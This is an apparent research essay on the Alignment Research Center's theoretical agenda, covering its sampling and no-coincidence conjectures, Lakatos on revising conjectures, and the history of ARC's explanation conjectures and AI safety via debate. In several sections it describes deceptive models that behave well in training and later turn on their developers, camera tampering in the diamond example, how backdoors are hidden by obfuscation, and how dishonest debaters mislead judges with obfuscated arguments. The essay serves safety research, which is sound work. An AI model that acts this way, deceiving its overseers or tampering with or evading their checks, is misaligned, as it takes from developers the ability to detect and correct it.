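Christiano also says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Researchers could apply this test long before they can explain a large model. Suppose that, on a small network, a method uses as much compute as training, but that its compute quadruples whenever training compute doubles. On a network that takes a million times as much compute to train, the method would use a million times as much compute as training. Measurements on a series of small networks could reveal that trend.

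However, if one method scales badly, ARC can try another without abandoning its agenda, and Christiano doesn't say how many failures would be too many. The AlgZoo models would make a good basis for a firmer commitment. ARC could say, for example, that it will reconsider the second bet if it still can't explain the 432-parameter network by a certain date.

### Would many successes settle the general claim?

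The principle covers every architecture, so successes on individual architectures can prove it only if one of them contains all the others. ARC considers such a case, a universal program that treats θ as code and runs it for up to a million steps. Any other architecture can be rewritten as code for that program with only a constant increase in length, so ARC argues that an estimator for the universal program would establish the whole principle. This case is as hard as the general claim, but it suggests that among smaller cases, systems that can carry out complicated computations, such as random recurrent networks, are better tests than half-spaces.

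A recent result shows that a run of successes can be misleading. ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling, by achieving a finite "cumulative squared error". Sampling can't achieve this because its squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. To keep the total finite, an estimator's squared error has to fall slightly faster than 1/N, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up.

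*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports estimators with this speed-up for several problems, including random logical formulas and products of random tensors. But the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof in a collaboration with ARC.

That summer, Christiano had written that ARC believed mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on all problems. The counterexample seems to rule out at least one natural reading of that belief. It does not refute the MSP, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match the empirical method.

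The stronger conjecture was also easier to refute. If no algorithm can achieve a speed-up, then no mechanistic algorithm can, whatever "mechanistic" means. Nobody can refute the MSP this way, because sampling is itself an algorithm that matches sampling. A refutation would have to show that every mechanistic algorithm falls short, which requires a definition of "mechanistic".

The smaller cases are also easier to confirm than to refute. ARC can settle one in its favour quickly if it finds an estimator and proves that it works. Evidence against a case will mostly be a lack of progress, which could mean that no such estimator exists or that ARC hasn't looked hard enough.

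The smaller cases also differ in how much a success would raise confidence in the principle. Suppose someone thinks the principle has a 0.5 probability of being true, and that a success on random networks is 90 per cent likely if it is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false. Three independent successes would raise the probability only to about 0.59. A single success on trained networks, with chances of 60 and 10 per cent, would raise it to about 0.86. These numbers are invented, but they show why one fully explained AlgZoo model could be stronger evidence than several further results about random networks. In the earlier example of a group that hedges until its confidence reaches 0.6, the three successes on random networks would leave the plan unchanged, while the one on trained networks would lead the group to commit.

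However, ARC only needs estimators for the kinds of networks that AI companies train, at a cost those companies would pay. With these, a counterexample to the principle in some exotic architecture would be no reason to stop. And if ARC could match sampling on random networks of every shape but still couldn't explain a trained network with 432 parameters, its second bet would look no safer than it does now.

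## Why might a proof or refutation change nothing?

A group can prove or refute its conjecture and still have no reason to change its plans. The conjecture may not match what the group believes, or it may guarantee that something exists without helping anyone find it. The agenda may have a weaker assumption elsewhere. The group may also explain the answer away.

### The statement misses the belief

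The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that if a circuit has a very surprising property, something in the circuit's structure explains why. The conjecture is weaker, because a verifier could accept the right circuits without detecting anything a mathematician would call an explanation. If somebody found a clever verifier that made the conjecture trivially true, ARC would want to revise it. ARC also thinks the conjecture is "more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons, than false for unsatisfying reasons".

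A proof of the conjecture would be unsatisfying if it worked only because some verifier could detect the property by sampling. So would a refutation that showed only that more than 1 per cent of random reversible circuits have the property, since no verifier could then accept all of those circuits and still reject 99 per cent of random ones. Hilton has said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property weren't extremely rare. But this would only mean that the property was a poor example of a coincidence, so ARC could keep its belief about coincidences and look for a better example.

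We can use the earlier payoff example to measure the loss from a mismatch. The group can commit to an agenda (payoff 100 if its belief is true, 0 if false), leave it (30 or 60), or hedge (70 or 45). If the belief has a 0.5 probability of being true, hedging has the highest expected payoff, 57.5. Learning whether the belief is true would raise the expected payoff by 22.5.

Now suppose mathematicians can settle only a formal statement, which holds with probability 0.9 if the belief is true and 0.5 if it is false. These numbers are invented, but they agree with ARC about which kind of mismatch is likelier. There is a 0.25 chance that the statement is true and the belief false, and only a 0.05 chance of the reverse. Bayes' rule then gives:

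probability that the statement is true = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

probability of the belief after a proof = 0.45 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.64

probability of the belief after a refutation = 0.05 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.17

After a proof the group should commit, which has an expected payoff of 64.3, compared with 61.1 for hedging. After a refutation it should leave, for 55 instead of 49.2. The value of the answer is:

0.7 × 64.3 + 0.3 × 55 − 57.5 = 61.5 − 57.5 = 4

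The conjecture is still two-sided, but it has lost more than four-fifths of its value. The next table shows what happens if the statement fits the belief better or worse.

| Chance the statement is true if the belief is true | Chance the statement is true if the belief is false | Belief after a proof | Belief after a refutation | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
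| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22.5 |

In the top row, a proof makes committing and hedging equally good for the group, so it has no reason to switch. The slightly looser statement has made the conjecture one-sided, meaning that only a refutation could change the group's strategy.

The table also suggests that, when writing a conjecture, it is more useful to rule out unsatisfying proofs than unsatisfying refutations. Starting from the second row, ruling out every unsatisfying proof would raise the value from 4 to 19, while ruling out every unsatisfying refutation would raise it only to 7.5. ARC was ruling out unsatisfying proofs when it rejected early versions of its conjecture, several of which had verifiers that were too easy to find.

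One reader of ARC's post urged ARC to show that the abstract conjecture implies, or is equivalent to, the concrete result ARC wants. If the conjecture implied the belief ARC acts on, it could never be true while the belief was false, and ARC would be in the row worth 19. If the two were equivalent, ARC would be in the last row. Mathematicians can prove an implication only between formal statements, though, and ARC's belief is informal. A theorem connecting the circuit conjecture to a formal claim about trained networks would narrow the gap, but somebody would still have to judge whether that claim matched ARC's belief.

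These calculations assume that the group learns only whether the statement is true, but it can also read the proof. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that some trick verifier exists, whether or not the belief is true, and that mathematicians will find the trick first if there is one. A proof that uses the trick then gives the group no evidence about the belief, so the group should keep hedging. But there is also a 0.2 chance of a proof that works by describing structure, which would show that the belief is true and raise the payoff from 70 to 100. That chance adds 6 to the value of the answer. The chance of a refutation still adds 1.75, so the total is 7.75, almost twice as much as before.

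How a verifier works could matter more to ARC than the fact that one exists. If the verifier relied on a trick, ARC would have to rewrite its conjecture, but nothing else about its research would have to change.

### An explanation exists but nobody can find it

Knowing that a short string exists is little help in finding it. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. The primes would fit into a few lines of text, and anyone who had them could check them by multiplication, but nobody has published them.

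The main version of the matching sampling principle has the same limitation, since it is only the claim that every network has a short explanation that would let an estimator match sampling. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman admits that "on its face the statement is not very useful" and gives a second version called "train and explain".

In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed into the parameters θ of a network. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random choices of training data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π. E's running time may be at most a constant multiple of T's, and its explanations must let the estimator match sampling on average. Neyman pictures E running alongside training and adding to π as T adds structure to the network.

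| | Main version | "Train and explain" |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks does it cover? | Every possible θ, including the worst | Those that a given training algorithm produces, on average |
| Where does π come from? | It only has to exist | E finds it |
| How much may finding it cost? | There is no limit | A constant multiple of the cost of training |

An alignment plan needs "train and explain", because ARC can train a model to lower its estimated risk of catastrophe only if it has an explanation of the model. If finding the explanation π takes as long as finding the model's parameters θ, a developer would need twice as long as for training alone, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

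Proving or refuting the main version would not settle what happens with realistic training. If it is true, every network has a good explanation, but E may need an impractical amount of computing power to find it. If it is false, the counterexample may be a θ that only an unlimited search could find, and gradient descent (the usual method of training networks) might never produce anything like it. Formally, the main version is "train and explain" with unlimited computing power for both T and E. ARC expects that whatever limits we put on T, some E can work within the same limits, but this is a further conjecture.

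Watching the training can reveal things that are hard to establish afterwards. Neyman describes a T that tries many random settings of θ and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is far from what its structure suggests. E can observe this search and record in π that the network is unlucky, but it can't give a short proof of that, so the estimator has to accept this advice without checking it. Neyman thinks checking such advice would make the estimator take about |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the length of θ. For a network with a trillion parameters, that would be at least a trillion times as long.

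David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, asked what would happen if ARC finished its method and took it to a company that was still building on a base model from 2024. ARC would have missed most of that model's training. Matolcsi thought the plan could fail for this reason, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Neyman also sketches a possible way to prove the main version, which is to build an estimator that works on every network that can't be compressed and, for any network that can, to let π be a compressed form of it. This would work if any structure that makes the estimator inaccurate also makes the network compressible. But Neyman is unsure whether E could find the compressed form in the time training takes, so such a proof might establish the main version and leave the useful one open.

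Even "train and explain" is only a claim that a suitable E exists. Such a result can provide little, as an example from graph theory shows. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved a theorem about networks of points and lines which implies that fast tests exist for a wide range of properties. In the 1980s, Michael Fellows and Michael Langston pointed out that one of these properties is whether we can build a given network in three-dimensional space without any of its loops forming a knot. A fast test for this had to exist, but the theorem didn't identify it.

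With a proof like that, ARC would know that the search for E was not hopeless, but it would still have no E to run. The theorem would also allow a constant of a million, which would make the result useless to a company. To change what ARC does next month, a proof would have to provide an actual E and a tolerable constant.

### Another assumption fails first

Matolcsi left ARC because of doubts about its agenda, and ARC recommends the resulting posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans. Matolcsi found the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible, and worried more that the agenda could fail even if the principle is true, because of what networks learn from data.

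Nothing inside GPT-2 explains why "Obama" follows "Barack", so an explanation of the network has to take some facts about the data as given. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can specify which ones. If an explanation takes too many facts as given, good behaviour in tests could be one of them, and the explanation would then miss deception.

Assuming too little is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but nothing in it connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But an algorithm that looks for such connections could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned, before it reached anything related to deception.

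A model's success is also harder to explain when it runs code or searches the web, because a full explanation has to cover why the code interpreter works and what is on the internet. ARC answered that the explanation needs to include only the information the model has. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success rather than its beliefs about that success.

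The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't cover any of this, and resolving it can be useless if a second assumption is doubtful. In the payoff example, suppose the agenda succeeds only if good explanations exist and researchers can also separate facts about the data from the model's own reasoning. If these are independent, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the agenda has a 0.125 chance of success. A proof that good explanations exist would raise this to 0.25, and a refutation would lower it to 0. Leaving is the best plan in all three cases, so neither result would change the plan unless the probability of the second assumption were above about 0.27.

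Matolcsi was roughly in this position, thinking the ambitious form of the agenda had about zero chance of succeeding. Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, and agreed that those odds would clearly justify the work. Leaving would still be the better choice at those odds under the invented payoffs, so ARC's researchers must think the ratio between the value of success and the value of their alternatives is far higher than 100 to 60.

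Hilton replied that the best case for ARC's research rested on an intermediate goal, not on the full plan that Matolcsi criticised. That goal was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. Hilton thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of networks would be. He accepted that even this goal was daunting, and said that ARC's top priority should be to come up with "concrete cruxes" and test them.

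Matolcsi answered that facts learned from data would get in the way of this smaller goal too, and asked for a useful application that avoided them. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it especially compelling.

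Hilton still thought the problem of data was no harder than the problem of explanations, and that it would become more concrete once ARC had a notion of explanation to work with. But he now thought it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent. A fairly short exchange with a critic had changed a senior researcher's priorities, at least slightly, without anyone proving a theorem.

Christiano returned to the objection in 2026 with a more definite answer. ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data from which it could derive the model's performance, without drawing a line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. For example, a tiny part of the network can store the simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But the fact that a particular model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would look for something else. Christiano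 also expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail on purely computational systems as well. If so, ARC is right to test those first.

Winer gives a simple example of how we could combine samples of real data with a mechanistic analysis of the model. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 1, and the model squares its input. We could run the model on N samples and average the outputs, which would give a squared error of about 6/N. Or we could use the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs, then calculate the average output from that estimate. The squared error would then be about 4/N, so we would need a third less data for the same accuracy.

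Real inputs don't follow a curve that we know in advance, and Winer says the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent very little time on these problems. But Winer also says that within a few months the problems went from ones ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. Matolcsi's objection has therefore become easier to test, though nobody has yet tested it on a realistic model.

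Matolcsi also said that one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would be extremely impressive, and would give some hope for explaining networks trained on real data. Explaining networks for a single task would be much weaker evidence. This is more useful to ARC than general doubt because it identifies an achievement that could change a critic's mind without anyone having to settle the no-coincidence conjecture.

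### A hope that is not yet a conjecture

One part of ARC's wider plan is still too vague to prove or refute. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras there will see. (ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to explain why the cameras show the diamond in ordinary cases, and to raise an alarm when that explanation no longer accounts for the picture.

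It is hard to say what counts as the same explanation. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots, which the AI guarding the vault defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training, so the detector might raise a false alarm. The detector could also miss a real betrayal. If a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later, then turns on its owners once that becomes the better way to get it, the model has the same reason for both.

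ARC proposed a way to tell tampering from honest protection. If an AI tampers with two cameras and we leave out one of its actions, one camera will show the diamond and the other an empty stand. If we leave out half the actions of an honest guard, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other. This method fails if the robber is also tampering with the cameras, because half the guard's actions might then protect only half the cameras, and the pictures would conflict. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

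Safe distillation, as ARC calls it, is a narrower problem with a clear definition. A trusted slow model and an untrusted fast one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where their answers differ. The detector must find these cases in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one. Matolcsi thinks even this looks infeasible in the worst case. For example, the fast model could be a chess network and the slow one a search of every possible game, and it is hard to see which parts of the network would correspond to parts of the search.

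For the general problem, Winer writes that the hope sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The work is mostly on hold. *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, comes closer to a candidate conjecture by asking whether a simple explanation of a model's normal behaviour will always fail to cover its bad behaviour. It calls this "pretty load bearing" for one approach. It also notes that "it normally acts normally" is a simpler account of a treacherous model than the truth, so a method that rewards simplicity too strongly could leave out the treachery.

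Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, so the agenda could continue without it. The plan does require a formal account of what behaviour to reward, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test techniques for this. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture could bring ARC no closer to either the formal account or a way to test those techniques.

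### The answer is explained away

ARC is right to keep the option of rewriting its conjecture, since researchers often misstate what they mean at first. But a group that can rewrite its conjecture after every unwelcome result never has to accept any of them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians and scientists respond to such results, and his work helps distinguish a fair revision from an excuse.

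Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) follows an imaginary class as it discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the formula is:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. This solid has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the same calculation gives 4.

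Some of the class want to save the formula by declaring that a hollow cube isn't a proper solid. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It is a bad habit because it can dismiss any counterexample, and nobody learns anything from it. Others want to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safer, but it excludes many dented solids that obey the formula and doesn't show what went wrong.

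Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The class's proof removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest out flat, as if it were made of rubber. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, because the inner surface is separate from the outer one. The class can then restrict the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way. The new theorem excludes the hollow cube because the proof fails for it, and still covers many dented solids.

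ARC made a repair of this kind to the matching sampling principle when it found that π could simply contain the answer. It added the random context, which removed the cause of the fault. Banning explanations that state the answer would have been a form of monster-barring. The repaired principle is stronger than the original, so it is easier to refute.

ARC has said that it would revise its conjecture after a trivial proof as well as after an unsatisfying refutation, even though a trivial proof would let it announce that it had been right. This also counts in ARC's favour, because a group that revises its conjecture only after refutations is probably protecting it.

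Lakatos later applied similar ideas to whole research programmes, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He argued that every programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. In one of his stories, an astronomer finds a planet straying from the path that Newton's laws predict. The astronomer keeps the laws and proposes an unseen second planet. When a new telescope fails to find it, the astronomer proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and so on.

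The no-coincidence principle has a similar place in ARC's thinking. Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A simple estimate starts at one half and treats the numbers as unrelated. Winer argues that if this assumption is wrong, there is a better heuristic argument that could correct the estimate. Neyman makes a similar argument about estimators: if one still does worse than sampling after reading the explanation π, then π must have been incomplete. If defenders of the principle can always reply that the right explanation is still missing, no single failure can count against it.

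Lakatos wouldn't object to this in itself, because he thought all good programmes protect their core. He judged a programme by whether its adjustments lead to new predictions, and whether some of those come true. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it. Lakatos calls a programme degenerating if its adjustments only catch up with facts that others have discovered.

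By this standard, ARC's recent record is fairly good but mixed. The matching sampling principle led to new estimators that beat sampling on wide random networks, which ARC's earlier methods hadn't managed. Christiano's decision to stop treating computational facts as inexplicable also removed an excuse ARC could have used later. But ARC has had little success so far with fully trained networks.

The same standard could help judge ARC's response if someone refuted the no-coincidence conjecture with a strange family of circuits. ARC might reply that networks produced by training are different. That would be a fair repair if ARC could say what makes them different and use the difference to predict something new, such as which small trained networks have short explanations. If ARC excluded the strange circuits only because they refuted the conjecture, that would be monster-barring.

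Lakatos didn't say when a group should give up. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and that it may be rational to stay with one as long as its members are honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this standard never requires anyone to stop, since it may always be reasonable to wait longer. The objection is serious for ARC, which has only until AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Lakatos's distinction can help ARC recognise an excuse, but ARC would have to set its own deadline.

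## Have answers to such questions redirected alignment research before?

In late 2022, Christiano set out two conjectures in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* and described how ARC should change course if they proved false. In 2020, researchers found a serious flaw in AI safety via debate, a proposal for two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. In both cases we can compare what people learned with what they worked on next.

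### Two conjectures and a ranking

In 2022, ARC planned to define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours of a model, and check whether each new instance of a behaviour had the usual explanation. This was meant to detect camera tampering, as in the example of the diamond in the vault. Christiano expected significant progress within six months on defining and checking explanations, but had no simple argument for why anyone should be able to find them.

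Christiano was hopeful because an explanation might be no larger than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If another 175 billion were enough to explain why it associates "happy" with "smile", a random search for the explanation would take no longer than a random search for the model. Training improves a model in small steps, so he needed each small change to the model to require no larger a change to its explanation.

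This isn't quite plausible, as Christiano showed with the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in the game might depend on a pattern that takes far more bits to describe. But if such a pattern matters because it often arises by chance, a search that uses as much compute as the game should find it too. So Christiano conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. He called this the tractability of explanation.

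The tractability of discrimination is the conjecture that we can efficiently find a test to separate good actions, which keep people safe, from bad ones, which only make them look safe. Christiano thought its failure would be the deeper problem. Without such a test, even perfect labels for complicated situations couldn't teach a model to report whether people were safe, and in some sense the model itself wouldn't know that it was tampering. He therefore planned to work on discrimination first, and said what would follow from several results:

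| Result | What Christiano expected to follow |
|---|---|
| An argument that discrimination is tractable | A very similar argument would probably show that explanation is tractable too |
| A refutation covering different mechanisms in general | ARC would look for special structure in the difference between good and bad actions |
| Failure to find explanations for arbitrary models | The rest of the plan could still produce practical methods and a precise goal for interpretability |
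| Clear impossibility of any decisive solution to alignment | A "major push to pivot to more empirical work" |

In principle, the discrimination conjecture was close to two-sided, because ARC would have moved on to different work after either answer. But the biggest change, a shift towards experiments, depended on a much broader finding that ruled out decisive solutions. Christiano defined a decisive solution as one that provably works under robust assumptions about machine learning and removes the existing reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower humanity. It is hard to imagine a theorem that would rule out every such solution. Christiano also thought decisive solutions accounted for only a minority of ARC's expected impact, so ARC had reasons to continue even without them.

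### Primes and numbers that look prime

Christiano soon considered a more general conjecture, that whenever two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same result, an efficient test can tell them apart. The hardest case he could find comes from testing whether a number n is prime. Fermat's test checks whether n divides aⁿ − a for a chosen number a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

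So a prime and a Carmichael number pass Fermat's test for different reasons, as with the real diamond and the faked picture. Suppose people knew no other test for primes and asked an AI for a large prime with some further property. If that property were rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the AI might search until it found a Carmichael number, and neither people nor the AI could tell from the test that the number wasn't prime.

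This isn't a counterexample, because better tests exist. The Miller–Rabin test also looks at the intermediate steps of a calculation like Fermat's. For n = 561 and a = 2, one of those steps gives 67, and the next squares it to get 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only numbers from 1 to 560 whose squares leave that remainder would be 1 and 560, so 561 must be composite. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before anyone thought of this one, and Christiano could see no automatic way to get from one to the other. AI developers might likewise have a test that can be fooled and not know the better one, as mathematicians did before the 1970s.

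He gave about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out tampering, so a proof would have been a much bigger surprise than a refutation. He didn't know of any counterexample, but considered this weak evidence, partly because nobody could say exactly when two mechanisms are distinct. If the conjecture failed, ARC could try to make fooling the cameras harder than doing the real task. It could also look for tampering that requires deliberate effort, or argue that a dangerous AI would have to understand its situation better than Fermat's test captures primality.

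### A theorem about hidden triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved a result that bears on both conjectures. A backdoor is a change that makes a model misbehave on a secret input, its trigger. They treated this as an analogy for a deceptive model, which behaves well in training and turns on its developers when it sees signs that training is over. Their version is a game between an attacker and a defender:

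1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no chance, because either function could be the backdoored version of the other.

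The defender can win easily when the functions are decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until they reach an answer. Suppose each tree has 1,000 possible end points and inputs are uniformly random. A random input has a 2⁻³⁰ chance of reaching any given end point 30 questions down, so at most about one input in a million gets that deep.

Suppose f needs a questions to classify x* and f* needs b. The two trees also disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs, a + b must be at least 60, so one of the trees needs 30 or more questions for x*. That tree is almost certainly f*, because x* was picked at random after the attacker had chosen f. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 30 or more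 questions, without running the tree on any other input.

Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscates it. After learning the trigger, the attacker alters the key so that it works everywhere except at the trigger, hard-codes the opposite output there, and obfuscates the result.

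This doesn't refute the conjecture that an efficient test always exists. For any particular f*, a trivial test is to compare the input with x*. Christiano had already made a similar point about obfuscated circuits. Someone who can undo the obfuscation can tell the mechanisms apart, and the information needed to do so is no longer than the circuit. The theorem is about the harder task of finding the test from the finished circuit alone. A defender who had the original key could calculate what f would have answered and spot the trigger at once.

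ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concluded that detection is infeasible in the worst case but might become feasible with information about how the model was trained. It suggested a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation. ARC thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction behind the worst-case result. It still took the result seriously because most trained networks are obfuscated in the informal sense that people can't understand them.

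But ARC had the idea of watching training before the theorem. In 2022, Christiano proposed learning explanations in parallel with the model to limit the computation needed to search for them. The theorem gave a stronger reason to do this, which is that an efficient search may be impossible once training is over. By 2025, Neyman had built the idea into "train and explain".

### What ARC did next

No one appears to have settled either conjecture, and ARC did not make its push towards experiments. In October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presented ARC's recent papers as parts of one research vision. ARC turned to competing with random sampling in 2025, and its work on anomaly detection is now mostly on hold. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, also from 2025, Matolcsi still thought nobody knew how an algorithm should divide limited compute among all the things it might explain. Christiano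 had called this step the main technical risk.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that it expects to keep working on such theory until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out. Its researchers therefore have to judge how much pessimism would justify a change. The backdoor theorem was a reason for pessimism, but it ruled out only one way of finding a test, and ARC already had another in mind.

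Staff changes make the record harder to interpret. ARC paused hiring in January 2024. Christiano, who had written the conditions, contributed to the backdoor paper before April 2024, while he was still at ARC, so he wasn't there to apply them when the paper came out that September. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano again, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number of full-time researchers on the agenda at one to ten. In a group that small, one person's departure or new idea can change the work as much as a theorem can. The turn to sampling, for example, did not require an answer to either conjecture.

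### The original hope for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this game against each other. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the judge can reward correct answers without being able to work them out.

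Complexity theory has a precise version of this hope. Suppose two people disagree about whether White can force a win in a board game that lasts 100 moves. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply by Black, and the number of sequences to cover multiplies at every turn. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both sides play perfectly, White wins this single game exactly when White can force a win.

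Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP and is probably much larger than either. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano later let each debater cross-examine the other, which extended the result to NEXP, where even the proof of a "yes" can be exponentially long.

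These theorems assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real AI systems to have it, but Barnes and Christiano hoped the systems would represent problems cleverly enough to find the weak point in an argument too large for anyone to read.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

They tested the method with people in all the roles, using physics questions. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, such as being evasive or making a vague claim and deciding later what it meant. The researchers could deal with these by changing the rules, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a trick that they couldn't fix.

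One of their examples uses RSA-2048, the product of two secret primes. The honest debater can run a primality test and show the number has factors. The dishonest debater says it has none and supports this with two claims, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which, since anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number. Whichever claim they discuss, the dishonest debater splits it again. The judge will almost certainly end up looking at a narrow range that contains no factors.

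Barnes and Christiano could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, so a judge who learned to distrust arguments about factors could still be misled. Their general recipe for defending a false claim F is to choose a statement A with even odds of being true, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. Each can be split again with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

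They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It is difficult because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always say there is a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater who trusts it and another who doesn't, and any step the judge checks is almost certainly right. Checking steps at random is reliable only if the argument is short or would survive a few errors.

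Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the complexity class MA, which are roughly those for which a debater could write out a full proof and a judge could check it using random choices. MA is far more limited than PSPACE or NEXP, and this restriction removed debate's main advantage over writing out the full proof.

Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute, and work on debate had continued. The experiments showed that people could exploit this weakness repeatedly, in ordinary language, without the judge being able to recognise it. This empirical finding seems to have had more effect than the theoretical point alone.

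Barnes and Christiano don't mention having decided beforehand what they would do if their hope failed. They concluded that they needed either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or a way to trust what models learn from data without debating it. They had been thinking about "learning the prior", an approach of the second kind, and judged that theory or experiments with AI models would suit it better than more experiments with people.

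### Repairing the method

Theorists later took up the search for a restricted class of arguments. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which debaters write out the entire argument in a form people can judge. The honest side can then always find the flaw, but the argument may be extremely long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, explains that the human-readable form of a computation can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own version is short.

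In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to breaking arguments into parts but changed one debater's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks a claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and she is rewarded only to the extent that she is right.

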